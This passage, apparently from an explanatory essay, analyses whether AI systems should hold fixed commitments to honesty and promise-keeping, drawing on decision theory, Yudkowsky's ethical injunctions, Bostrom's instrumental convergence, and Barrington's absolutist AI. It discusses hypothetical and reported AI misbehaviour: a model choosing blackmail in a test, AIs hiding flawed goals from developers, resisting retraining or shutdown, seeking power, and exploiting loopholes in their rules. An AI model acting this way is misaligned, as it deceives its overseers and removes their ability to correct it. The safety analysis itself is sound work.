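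Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same result in a different way. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. When the agent observes that it has arrived in the city, it uses that observation to look up what its policy requires, not as a reason to disregard the driver's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their own theory that also chooses whole policies, so the differences between the two theories don't matter here.

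Suppose the driver is 99 per cent accurate, both with agents who will pay and with agents who won't. An agent with a policy of paying has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of $10,990. An agent with a policy of refusing has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of $990,000. Paying is still the better policy if the driver's accuracy is only slightly above 50 per cent, because the lift is worth so much more than the payment.

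Critics say that the agent can see it is already in the city, so paying now gains it nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison holds the driver's decision fixed while changing the choice she was predicting. They add that an agent following causal decision theory would willingly bind itself in advance to pay, and they find it odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend its own replacement. An old objection to similar cases is that they merely reward irrational people. Parfit's demon did reward people for holding particular beliefs about rationality, but the driver cares only whether the agent will pay.

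A second case has the same structure. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 and one with $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that both were full. Most people think it rational to take both boxes, although many of them would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions depend too much on how the story is told to be worth much. But they mention one difference that seems important, which is that refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life. People who would pay the driver and take both boxes may simply believe in keeping promises.

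### The updateless agent in the trust game

The earlier comparison of the honest agent and the opportunist applies here, except that a single agent now chooses between the two policies. If the partner predicts the agent correctly with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 1 + 2q from honouring trust and 5 − 4q from betraying it. An updateless agent therefore honours trust exactly when q is above 2/3.

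| Chance of a correct judgment (q) | Updateless agent's policy | It expects | An honest agent expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Betray | 3 | 2 |
| 0.6 | Betray | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | Honour | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | Honour | 3 | 3 |

An updateless agent behaves just like an honest one when its partners predict it well, so a separate commitment to honesty would add nothing in those cases. It cheats partners who predict it badly, leaving them worse off than an honest agent would. The updateless agent itself never does worse than the honest one in this game. Its good conduct still comes from its goals, since it honours trust only where a policy of doing so serves them best.

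To predict what an agent she knows is updateless will do, a partner also needs to know how well the agent believes she can predict it. A plain promise-keeper is easier to predict because its conduct doesn't depend on this belief. The table leaves out this advantage because it gives both agents the same q.

### Integrity as a working rule

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned this kind of reasoning into a practical rule in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He chooses actions by their consequences, but when he imagines picking an action, he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If you have told him a secret and he is tempted to pass it on, he counts the loss he would have suffered if you had known he would pass it on and never told him.

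In the trust game, betrayal is worth 1 under the rule, because a partner who knew about it would not have trusted the agent. Honouring the trust is worth 3, so an agent that follows the rule honours it whatever q is. At q = 0.6, this agent gives up the extra 0.4 that an updateless agent would expect from cheating.

Christiano argues that the pretence is close to the truth. Everything you expect of him comes from your dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, your reading of his character and your reasoning about what he will do. Each of these depends partly on how he decides. Some of that dependence is ordinary cause and effect, and some of it counts only for someone who accepts a theory like Dai's, as Christiano does.

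Christiano also thinks that acts others are unlikely to notice matter more than they seem to. Suppose Alice has either a 50 or a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has treated her badly. Christiano expects her to react up to about ten times as strongly if she notices at 5 per cent, partly because she has less other evidence about how Bob behaves when he is hard to catch, and partly because deterring him takes a larger penalty. In the trust game, betrayal gains the agent 2. A loss of 4 would cancel that gain at a 50 per cent chance of discovery, but at 5 per cent the loss would have to be 40. A penalty that large can deter a person with a career and friends to lose, but not an agent that has less than 40 at stake or that nobody can ever catch.

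Christiano accepts that the level of integrity that is best for him may be slightly below 100 per cent. He chooses 100 per cent anyway, because he cares about the people around him, expects to get some of the benefit back, and finds it easier to follow a simple rule than to calculate when to cheat. An AI would need similar reasons to do the same, and the theory of choice doesn't provide all of them.

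The rule also permits some lies. Christiano says he will probably lie if someone asks him a question he doesn't want to answer and refusing would reveal the secret. Similarly, in Miller and colleagues' castle example, an AI that can't lie reveals that its castle is weak by staying silent. An AI working for two rival firms might lie for this reason when one asks whether the other has made an offer. A strictly honest AI could protect the secret only by refusing all such questions, even when the answer is harmless.

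Promises aren't absolute under the rule either. Christiano tries to do what he said he would, but he weighs his word like any other consideration. He thinks this is better than following firm rules, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any, and because someone bound only by the literal content of their word is not much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. One commenter objected that people trust those who meet ordinary standards of integrity, even if a cleverer standard might recommend something else. Christiano's examples are close enough to ordinary standards to avoid this objection, but it would apply to an AI that reached surprising exceptions by long calculation.

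Six years later, Christiano still endorsed the post but had become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify all such norms by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error.

### Where a good policy and honesty part ways

The threshold of 2/3 assumes that the partner's judgment depends on what the agent decides. The partner can often be right without this being true. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but giving up smoking makes no one safer, because the decision doesn't affect the lesion. Similarly, suppose a supplier ships to any AI from one developer because nine in ten of that developer's systems have paid. The supplier is usually right, but it would ship to this AI whatever the AI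 decided. A policy of honouring the trust gives the AI 3 and a policy of betraying it gives 5, so an updateless AI betrays.

The answer changes if the developer's other systems are copies of this one. They run the same decision procedure, so a policy of betrayal would have shown up in the record that the supplier relied on. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting an agent from its decision procedure to judging it by its reputation. But a reputation is evidence about the procedure that earned it, and if the developer has since retrained the AI, the old record may not depend on how the retrained AI decides.

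Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision procedure. There is also no satisfactory account of how to reason about the procedure giving an output that logic rules out. Two updateless systems could therefore disagree about whether to pay the same supplier.

Gullible partners are at particular risk of betrayal. Suppose half of an agent's partners predict it perfectly, the other half trust everyone, and the agent can tell which is which. If it keeps faith with the first group and betrays the second, its average payoff is 4, compared with 3 for an honest agent. The first group still trusts it because they correctly predict how it will treat them. PrudentBot cheated unconditional cooperators for much the same reason. Christiano's rule avoids this by having the agent act as if the gullible partners also knew how it would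 treat them.

An updateless agent's results also depend on what it knew when it fixed its policy. If it believed that q was 0.6 when its partner's real accuracy was 0.9, it would plan to betray and would average 1.4, while an honest agent would average 2.8. The opposite mistake does less damage, because an agent that believed q was 0.9 when it was really 0.6 would honour trust and average 2.2 instead of 2.6. An agent that thinks the two values equally likely should honour trust, because its average estimate of q is 0.75.

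Learning more doesn't always help, because it matters what an agent already knew when it began to choose by policy. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following causal decision theory would, if it could, switch to a different theory for future cases but keep the old one for cases already under way. A buyer's AI that made this switch on Wednesday would keep its word to suppliers who judged it from then on. It would still cheat the supplier who had shipped on Monday, because nothing it decided on Wednesday could affect that supplier's judgment.

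Choosing a policy with very little knowledge also has dangers. A policy of ignoring every threat may look best in advance, but an updateless agent that had adopted it would let the bomb go off rather than give up a coconut. And if agents adapt to whatever policies others have fixed, each has a reason to fix its own policy before learning the others', which can lead to a race to commit first.

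## Do fixed commitments protect against an AI's mistaken goals or reasoning?

Most of the arguments for commitment so far depend on other people trusting the agent or predicting what it will do. The smoker's resolution to quit was an exception, because it protected her from her own bad judgment at the party. An AI may need similar protection even if nobody could ever tell whether it was honest, because it could wrongly conclude that it should break its word.

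Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) considers an AI whose developers are still working on its goals. If the AI concluded that it should deceive them, anyone who learned of this would suspect a mistake in the goals. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that if the AI ever decides that fooling its programmers is right, it shuts down instead. An AI that understood it was unfinished would have reason to keep this rule even while rewriting its own code, because it would regard a later decision to deceive as a probable malfunction. It would also expect its malfunctioning later self to decide against shutting down, so the shutdown has to be automatic, with no chance to recalculate. Yudkowsky had not worked out the mathematics of such an AI, and called it "only a dream".

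Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "ethical injunction" to mean a rule against doing something even when it seems right. His example is that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, because they are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where murder is right. He gives two reasons for such rules. The first is that human brains are "corrupted hardware", so someone who decides to rob banks for the greater good has probably fooled himself. The second is that some kinds of act occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered.

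### Why most verdicts for betrayal would be wrong

Suppose that breaking a promise is best in 1 case in 1,000. Suppose also that an AI detects 95 per cent of those cases, but wrongly recommends breaking the promise in 2 per cent of the rest. Over 100,000 promises, the results would be as follows.

| | Betrayal is truly best | Keeping faith is truly best | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI concludes it should betray | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
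| AI concludes it should keep faith | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 verdicts for betrayal (about 4.5 per cent) are correct. An AI that acted on all of them would commit about 21 mistaken betrayals for every justified one, which would do more good than harm only if the average gain from a justified betrayal were more than about 21 times the average loss from a mistaken one.

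Getting better at spotting real exceptions hardly changes this. Even if the AI caught all 100 of them, it would still be right less than 5 per cent of the time when it judged that it should break a promise. To be right half the time, it would have to cut its false alarms from 2 per cent of ordinary cases to about 0.1 per cent. Reconsidering can add errors. If the AI reconsidered each promise ten times, with an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, and broke the promise the first time it concluded that it should, it would do so wrongly in 18 per cent of ordinary cases.

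Sometimes the gain may be large enough to justify betrayal. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink it, because it was carrying heavy water that Germany needed for its atomic programme. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him, decided that doing so might endanger the mission, and only thanked him. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky can't fault what Haukelid did, although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. That doubt matters because an agent has to make its own estimate of the gain. An agent that is wrong about whether to betray can also be wrong about the size of the gain, and an exaggerated estimate will easily exceed a threshold of 21.

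### Can the agent correct for its own errors?

An agent that knows all this can work through the table, treat each verdict for betrayal as only 4.5 per cent likely to be right, and break its word only when the gain is more than 21 times the loss. It would then keep nearly all its promises, but could still act in a case like Haukelid's. Its honesty would still be derived from its goals, so it would be only a maxim in Rawls's sense. If the agent's estimates are accurate, this approach will do better than a fixed rule.

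Yudkowsky anticipated the reply and asked, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for less strictness, whereas an unbiased correction should sometimes make them stricter. He was describing people he had met, and an AI might not share their bias. But to correct for its own errors, an AI would need to know how often it makes them. If it thought its false-alarm rate was 0.01 per cent when it was really 2 per cent, it would believe that about 90 per cent of its verdicts for betrayal were right. It can't discover the true rate by using the same judgment that produced the errors.

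An AI with a mistaken goal cannot correct itself. Suppose a firm wants to keep its suppliers, but training has left its purchasing AI caring only about how much cash the firm holds at the end of each month. The AI may correctly calculate that withholding a payment serves this goal. Checking its reasoning won't help, because the reasoning contains no error. Making the AI resolute or updateless wouldn't help either, because it would still choose the best plan or policy for month-end cash.

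Developers may not know what their training has taught. When Claude 4 chose blackmail in a test scenario, its developer, Anthropic, had not yet investigated the cause, and one of several plausible explanations was that its own training was unintentionally encouraging the behaviour. A commitment against blackmail might have prevented this, but training can fail to instil a commitment just as it can instil the wrong goal. Suppose each failure happens one time in ten. If the two are independent, both happen one time in a hundred. If a single flaw causes both, the AI has a bad goal and nothing to restrain it one time in ten, so trying to instil the commitment has added no protection. Developers therefore have reason to teach and test commitments separately from goals.

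The rule is goal-derived only in the sense that the developer adopts it because it serves the developer's goals. The AI has to follow it without deriving it from its own goals, since those may be wrong.

Even an AI with the right goals can be misled by its evidence. A supplier's rival could send the purchasing AI forged documents showing that the supplier launders money for terrorists. The 2 per cent false-alarm rate came from ordinary dealings, and doesn't apply to someone who keeps trying forgeries until one works. The AI could allow for forgers if it knew how common they were, but how common they are depends partly on how the AI responds to them. If the rival knows that the AI will pay the supplier regardless of such documents, it gains nothing by forging them. The AI benefits from giving up an option, much as Schelling's house buyer did. But it would also pay a supplier that really did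 launder money. A defeasible commitment that lapsed on a court order would reduce this risk, provided the AI could verify the order.

A second opinion is a poor safeguard when it comes from a copy of the same model. If the AI betrayed only when an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated errors agreed, it would commit about 90 justified betrayals and 40 mistaken ones in 100,000 promises, so 69 per cent of its betrayals would be justified. A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes would approve all 1,998 mistaken betrayals, leaving the justified share at 4.5 per cent, the same as with no reviewer. An AI that treated its copy as independent would therefore be badly overconfident. Shared errors can also cause many betrayals at once. If thousands of copies misread the same news report, they could stop paying thousands of suppliers on the same day, whereas one employee who misread it might stop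 paying only one.

A developer can still use the AI's judgment when the AI has a fixed commitment. If the AI thinks an exception is justified, it can keep its promise and report the case to a person, who is less likely to make the same mistake. With the numbers above, somebody would have to review about 2 per cent of promises, and some justified exceptions would come too late.

### Which rules deserve this protection?

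An injunction protects a bad rule as well as a good one. In the comments on *Ethical Injunctions*, one reader pointed out that people might be raised to treat "Never question our noble leader" as a rule that nobody should feel clever enough to break. Another thought that most religious people already follow something like the shutdown rule when they meet an argument against their faith.

The false-alarm calculation suggests that a rule deserves protection when real exceptions are rare, the agent often thinks it has found one, and mistakes are hard to undo. A rule against deceiving the developers of an unfinished AI meets these conditions well, because deception may prevent them from ever finding the AI's faults. A rule against paying a supplier late meets them less well, because the firm can usually make up for the delay by paying interest.

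Other readers questioned the shutdown itself. One asked whether doing nothing is always the safe alternative, and what would stop the AI from reasoning its way around the rule before it shut down. Another worried that the rule might stay in the AI forever. Yudkowsky conceded that this was tricky and said he wasn't sure he could endorse any injunction that held in every possible state of mind.

### Why mistaken goals lead to power

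Different errors in an AI's goals could lead to the same worrying behavior. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal that extends into the future if the agent survives, keeps that goal, reasons better and controls more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could always use more computers. Even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recount the paperclips if it had no better use for those resources.

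The purchasing AI that cares about month-end cash would therefore have a reason to hide that goal from its developer, because a corrected version would leave the firm with less cash. Yudkowsky's rule should prevent this kind of deception.

The thesis concerns reasons, which other considerations can outweigh. Bostrom notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks technology to do it easily or faces rivals of similar power. Cooperating with people might also be the best way for an AI to achieve its goal, such as calculating digits of pi. But if circumstances changed and it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Good conduct that derives from an AI's goals is therefore reliable only while circumstances make it useful for those goals.

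### Do virtuous agents seek power too?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott asked whether instrumental convergence also applies to agents moved by virtues. The answer depends on whether the agent tries to spread the virtue or only acts on it. An AI that wants as much honesty in the world as possible has all of Bostrom's reasons to seek power, because more influence could help it make more people honest. An AI that simply acts honestly doesn't have those reasons, because extra computers wouldn't make its next answer any more honest. But if it also wants to be honest next year, it has some reason to keep itself running and to resist retraining.

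The 2026 Gradient essay *After Orthogonality* proposes a decision rule summed up as "promote x x-ingly". Under this rule, a kind agent tries to bring about future kindness, but mainly by kind means. The agent scores each act for its own kindness and adds a score for the future kindness it is likely to produce. Both scores have upper limits, and the limit for future kindness is lower.

Suppose an act can score up to 10 for its own kindness and up to 3 more for its effect on future kindness. A kind act that scores 8 and has no effect on the future totals 8. A slightly less kind act that scores 7 and does a great deal for future kindness totals 10, so the agent prefers it. A violent seizure of power that scores 1 can total at most 4, however much kindness would follow. The agent can therefore give up a little kindness now for the sake of the future, but it won't do something monstrous for that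 reason.

The Gradient adds that kind acts must ordinarily be effective at producing more kindness, or agents that act kindly would lose out to agents that pursue future kindness by any means. It also admits that narrower commitments may not be enough. An AI devoted to doing mathematics mathematically could perhaps count getting more computers as part of the work, and a marriage therapist AI on Mars might strip the Earth for computing power to serve one couple better. The essay therefore argues that virtues such as kindness and honesty must govern everything the agent does. Even then, an AI could mistakenly rate a takeover as kind to the people it meant to protect.

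### Is virtue just another goal?

Any consistent way of making decisions amounts to maximising some utility function, but only if the function can score anything, including the acts themselves. A sceptic may cite this to support the view that a promise-keeper just has one more goal, but Bostrom's argument depends on goals about how the world turns out, and not all conduct fits that description. For example, suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms but always moves to the other. If it valued being in one room more, it would stay there, so its behaviour doesn't maximise any scoring that ranks one room above the other.

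Honest reporting is a more useful example. Suppose a firm gives an AI the goal of making its stock report match the number of crates in the warehouse. If the report lists too few crates, the AI could achieve the goal by throwing away the extra crates. An honest reporter would change only the report, but the goal doesn't specify which of the two the AI may change.

A more serious version of the objection is practical. Critics doubt that virtue offers a general method for turning intelligence into action, as searching for the act with the best outcome does. A programmer could specify what a loyal AI friend does in each situation, which would avoid any general drive for power, but every new situation would add work. Defenders answer that virtue in Aristotle's sense includes practical wisdom, the ability to work out what loyalty requires by predicting consequences. The Gradient's rule also partly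 answers the objection, since an agent that can score acts for kindness can use the rule to choose among them. A language model can attempt the scoring in situations that no programmer foresaw, because it has learned from human writing what people call kind. It is much less certain that the model would score acts well in unfamiliar situations where power is within reach.

Useful AI systems will also have ordinary goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects much of the safety that comes from an AI's motives to depend on the AI being something like virtuous or dutiful when it has a chance to go rogue, and less on it wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. He argues that its motives needn't resemble human ones so long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. But he acknowledges the worry that an AI with long-term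 goals will look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest plan that its commitments don't rule out. For example, a purchasing AI that never breaks a promise might learn to word its promises so that they don't bind it to anything. Training can encourage this, because a developer who rewards results also rewards any loophole that improves them.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that an AI needs both a desire for results and a desire to act virtuously, but that the first may crush the second in the long run. It also warns that human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power, which a superintelligent AI would not face. Evidence that people cooperate more when someone may be watching gives this some support, though developers may be able to train an AI to be honest without the pressures that made people honest.

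*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is more pessimistic. It imagines sealing AI systems in a box and opening it much later to find as much intellectual progress as human civilisation has made over centuries. It argues that the systems must either pursue results ruthlessly from the start or come to do so along the way, because selection for what works would gradually dilute whatever they had learned from human writing. This argument applies to AI systems that develop for a very long time with nobody correcting them. It gives developers a reason not to leave systems alone for that long, but it doesn't show that a commitment would fail in an AI that buys supplies if its developer regularly tests whether the commitment still holds.

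## Should the commitment be a rule, a valued outcome or a trait of character?

A developer who wants to train an AI to be honest, and then test whether the training worked, has to decide what form the honesty should take. It could be a rule that the AI never lies. It could be an outcome the AI values, such as there being as little lying as possible. Or it could be a trait, such as caring whether people understand the AI correctly. In most conversations all three lead to the same honest answer, but they can lead to different answers when one lie would prevent several others.

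### One lie to prevent five

Suppose our purchasing AI discovers that five AI agents working for other firms, all on the same platform, are about to tell their suppliers falsely that payment is on its way. If the purchasing AI reports a security breach, the platform's operator will suspend the five agents before they send their messages. There has been no breach, but the operator probably won't act in time on an honest warning about the lies.

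An AI that wants as little lying as possible will falsely report a breach to the operator if that stops other agents from deceiving five suppliers, because one lie is fewer than five. An AI with a rule against lying won't make the report, even though the other agents will then deceive the suppliers. An AI that cares about being understood correctly won't either, because the report would give the operator a false belief. It would still send an honest warning, and might also write to the suppliers.

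The rule and the trait permit different things if the platform had a real breach last year. The AI could then write "Your platform has had a security breach", which is true, and let the operator assume the breach is happening now. A rule against lying permits this message, but the trait of honesty doesn't, because the AI knows the operator will misunderstand it.

Philosophers usually discuss such cases with killings instead of lies. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, imagines that the Mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, and uses the word "constraint" for a rule that forbids the killing whatever the consequences. Constraints are puzzling because concern for the victims seems to favour breaking them. Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Civic Trust*, argues that people observe them partly to be worthy of trust. Others can be open with someone who observes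 constraints, without worrying that this person will use what they reveal against them. The platform's operator can believe a rule-following AI's breach report without knowing what is happening elsewhere. If the AI's goal is to minimise lying, the operator has to wonder each time whether a false report would prevent lies somewhere else.

Making the AI care more about lying doesn't solve this as long as it counts everyone's lies equally. If each lie counts as a loss of 1,000, the false report leads to a loss of 1,000 and the honest course to a loss of 5,000. A larger penalty widens the gap.

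An AI that tries to minimise only its own lies would refuse to make the false report. But it might lie to its developer today to avoid retraining that would make it lie five times next year. The Gradient essay *After Orthogonality* describes an extreme case in which an AI that wants to maximise its own lifetime transparency has reason to seize power so that nobody can make it less transparent. An AI with a rule against lying now would tell its developer the truth and accept that retraining may make it lie later.

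Howard explains why a single ranking of outcomes, shared by everyone, seems unable to copy a constraint against killing. Suppose Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill someone to stop the other two from killing. To copy the constraint for Hans, the ranking must place killings by Franz and Jens above a killing by Hans alone. A killing by Hans alone ranks above killings by Hans and Franz, because an extra killing always makes things worse. To copy the constraint for Jens, the ranking must place killings by Hans and Franz above a killing by Jens alone, which in turn ranks above killings by Franz and Jens. Killings by Franz and Jens would therefore rank above themselves, which is a contradiction.

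The usual solution gives each agent its own ranking. Howard proposes keeping one ranking but letting it distinguish "I kill" from "Hans kills", even when Hans himself is thinking both thoughts. A designer could use either method, but would also have to decide what "I" covers for an AI with many copies. If the AI counts its copies' lies as its own, it has a reason to tell one lie to stop five copies from lying.

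### Penalties, priorities and removed options

A designer can express a rule against lying in at least three mathematical forms. Let L be the number of lies the AI would tell if it took a given action, and V the other good the action would do.

- With a finite penalty, the AI picks the act with the highest V − cL, where c is the penalty for each lie.
- With a lexical priority, the AI picks the act with the smallest L, and looks at V only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.
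- With a restriction on the option set, the AI deletes every act for which L is above zero, and then picks the highest V among the acts that remain.

The table shows how they differ when c is 1,000.

| Form | One lie would gain 500 | One lie would gain 1,000,000 | The AI must tell either one lie or two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite penalty | Doesn't lie | Lies | Tells one, unless the second gains over 1,000 |
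| Lexical priority | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie | Tells one |
| Restricted options | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie | Has no option left |

An infinite penalty is a poor substitute for a lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease. The drugs have different chances of killing the patient: 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. If a death counts as an infinite loss, any chance of death is an infinite expected loss, so all three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them. With a lexical priority on avoiding death, the doctor compares the chances of death directly and picks the safest drug.

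A finite penalty can also act as an absolute prohibition if the benefits weighed against it have an upper limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people are saved. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, though enough of them can justify a risk of killing an innocent person of up to 10 per cent. Smith objects that such a limit gives some people's wellbeing less weight than others', since each further person saved adds less to the total.

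### When every act carries some risk

In practice an AI rarely knows for certain whether an act will break a rule. Promises show the problem most clearly. A payment can fail because a bank's computers go down, so any promise to pay carries some risk of a broken promise. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, goes further and points out that whatever you do now might break a promise you have forgotten making. He considers three policies that a believer in absolute rules could adopt:

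- **No risk.** The rule then forbids every act, including staying in bed.
- **Any risk short of certainty.** The rule then almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.
- **Risk up to a threshold.** The rule then applies only when the chance of breaking it is high enough.

A rule against lying might escape the problem if an agent can know its own intentions, because lying depends on intention. Huemer considers a similar defence of rules against intentional harm, and reports the objection that people can't be certain of their intentions. The rule could be limited to conscious intentions, but nobody yet knows how to distinguish conscious from unconscious intentions in a language model.

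Thresholds are the natural compromise, but they give odd results when risks add up. Suppose an AI may make a promise if the chance of breaking it is below 1 per cent. It may then promise payment to each of two suppliers, with a 0.8 per cent risk of failure each time. The chance that at least one payment fails is about 1.6 per cent, so the AI may not make both promises in a single contract. It seems absurd that splitting the contract in two should make it acceptable.

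The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the threshold separately to each person at risk. Both promises would then pass, whether the AI made them together or apart. But Huemer points out that this favours spreading risk over many people. The AI could make a promise to each of 1,000 suppliers, with a 0.9 per cent risk of breaking each one, and expect to break nine. But it couldn't make a promise with a 1.1 per cent risk to a single supplier.

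Smith discusses another kind of threshold, taken from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, which lets an agent ignore any outcome that is improbable enough and then apply the lexical priority to the rest. Smith himself would instead have the agent ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows how much a probability threshold depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray and killing civilians, and each ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.3 per cent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he can't ignore the risk and must not fire. Doris's will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2 per cent, so Doris ignores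 both and fires.

### Barrington's absolutist AI

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) avoids this by rounding the expected violation instead of the probability. The AI multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability, adds up the results, and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number. It then picks the act with the smallest rounded violation, breaking ties in favor of the act expected to do the most good. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 for both Boris and Doris, so the rule treats them alike.

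Suppose each broken promise counts as 1 and the AI rounds expected violations to the nearest 0.02. A promise with a 0.8 per cent risk of failure has an expected violation of 0.008, which rounds to zero, so the AI may make the promise if it is useful. A 2.5 per cent risk gives 0.025, which rounds to 0.02. If the AI can avoid making that promise without risking another violation, it must do so, whatever the benefit of making it. The same applies to a 0.8 per cent risk of breaking 100 promises at once, which gives an expected violation of 0.8. If the AI has to choose between violations of 0.200 and 0.201, both round to 0.20, so it chooses the act that does more good.

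The contract problem remains. The risks of two promises made separately still round to zero, while the same two made together carry a risk of 0.016, which rounds to 0.02. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risk. An AI that makes thousands of payments would therefore need to keep a running total of its risks, and if many copies of it are working, they would presumably have to share that total. Someone also has to choose the 0.02, and Barrington says only that it depends on the context.

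An AI of this kind doesn't maximise expected value. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. A 1 per cent risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger. Yet if he knew that the next chamber was loaded, the rule would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber.

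Barrington doesn't think this makes Ronnie irrational, because an absolutist judges acts by more than their outcomes. But it gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber, since whatever he found would stop him from saving anyone. An AI with such a rule against false statements could have a reason not to check a claim it wanted to make, so its developer would need to add a duty to check.

Barrington claims that absolute constraints have four safety benefits. The first is protection against mistaken goals, because an AI that wants to kill millions of people is far more likely to have bad goals than to be right. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for ethical injunctions.

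A second benefit of an absolute constraint is that it can restrain an AI that people would want to stop even though its values are correct by some standard. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make a hundred people happy could instead make a million artificial beings ten times happier. An AI that maximised wellbeing would then want to replace humanity with these beings. Its developers could try to prevent this by teaching it that humans matter more than any number of them, but if that is false, the AI may find evidence against it. The AI may also draw further false conclusions, such as that human DNA is what matters, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it. With an absolute constraint, the AI can believe that replacing humanity would be better and still not do it.

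The third benefit is that people could correct the AI or shut it down. Earlier proposals tried to make an AI indifferent to being switched off, which is hard because it has to value staying on and being switched off exactly equally. Barrington's AI would prefer to stay on, but would have duties not to interfere with the off switch and to shut down when someone pressed it. The fourth benefit is that a constraint can stop an AI that learns by trial and error from trying something disastrous even once.

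To train such an AI, a developer could penalise it for taking risks even when they turn out well. If a painkiller has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, the AI would lose reward for prescribing it even when it cured the headache. Or the developer could train two parts separately, one that proposes whatever earns the most reward and one that vetoes proposals that are too likely to violate a duty.

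Barrington argues that the proposing part would learn to give up on plans it expects the vetoing part to reject. It could learn in the same way which harmful plans the vetoing part fails to recognise. Barrington acknowledges that an AI will look for loopholes, so the duties need precise wording. For example, an AI forbidden to kill people could make them so miserable that they kill themselves. A duty not to lie has a loophole that is much easier to find, because the AI can still mislead people with true statements, as in the message about last year's breach.

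### A dutiful AI could still be dangerous

Following a duty could be dangerous even if the duty is well worded. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this could happen with standard versions of deontology, moral theories that judge acts mainly by duties rather than results. Many modern deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for giving benefits. Having a child causes someone to experience both pain and pleasure. If causing the pain is justified only when the pleasure is far greater, and in most lives it is not far greater, then it is wrong to have children.

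An AI that accepted this argument wouldn't necessarily attack anyone. Deontologists usually hold that each agent is responsible for its own acts, so the AI need not kill people to stop them from having children. But some also think that agents should prevent themselves from committing worse wrongs later. If the AI expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, it might foresee helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> beings or more, and decide that disabling ten billion humans now was the lesser wrong. If its duties ruled out force, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might be extremely persuasive.

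Other versions of deontology have different problems. One holds that numbers don't matter, so a million deaths are no worse than one. Some of its defenders would use a weighted lottery to decide whether to save a few people or many. D'Alessandro calculates that if an AI had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, such a lottery would give a one-in-three chance of extinction.

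A careful reasoner could reject these arguments. D'Alessandro himself thinks another philosopher has answered a related one, which concludes that people should do as little as possible because almost any act affects who will be born. He argues that most people would take it as evidence against their moral theory if it recommended extinction, but that we can't count on an AI to do the same.

An obvious remedy is to add absolute safety rules to the theory. D'Alessandro replies that there is no generally accepted way to apply absolute rules under risk. The AI must also be able to rank forbidden acts, so that it would cause a thousand deaths rather than extinction if it had to choose. Barrington's rounding allows such a ranking, but deleting forbidden options does not. D'Alessandro also worries that the added rules could contradict the theory's own duties, leaving it unclear what the AI should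 do.

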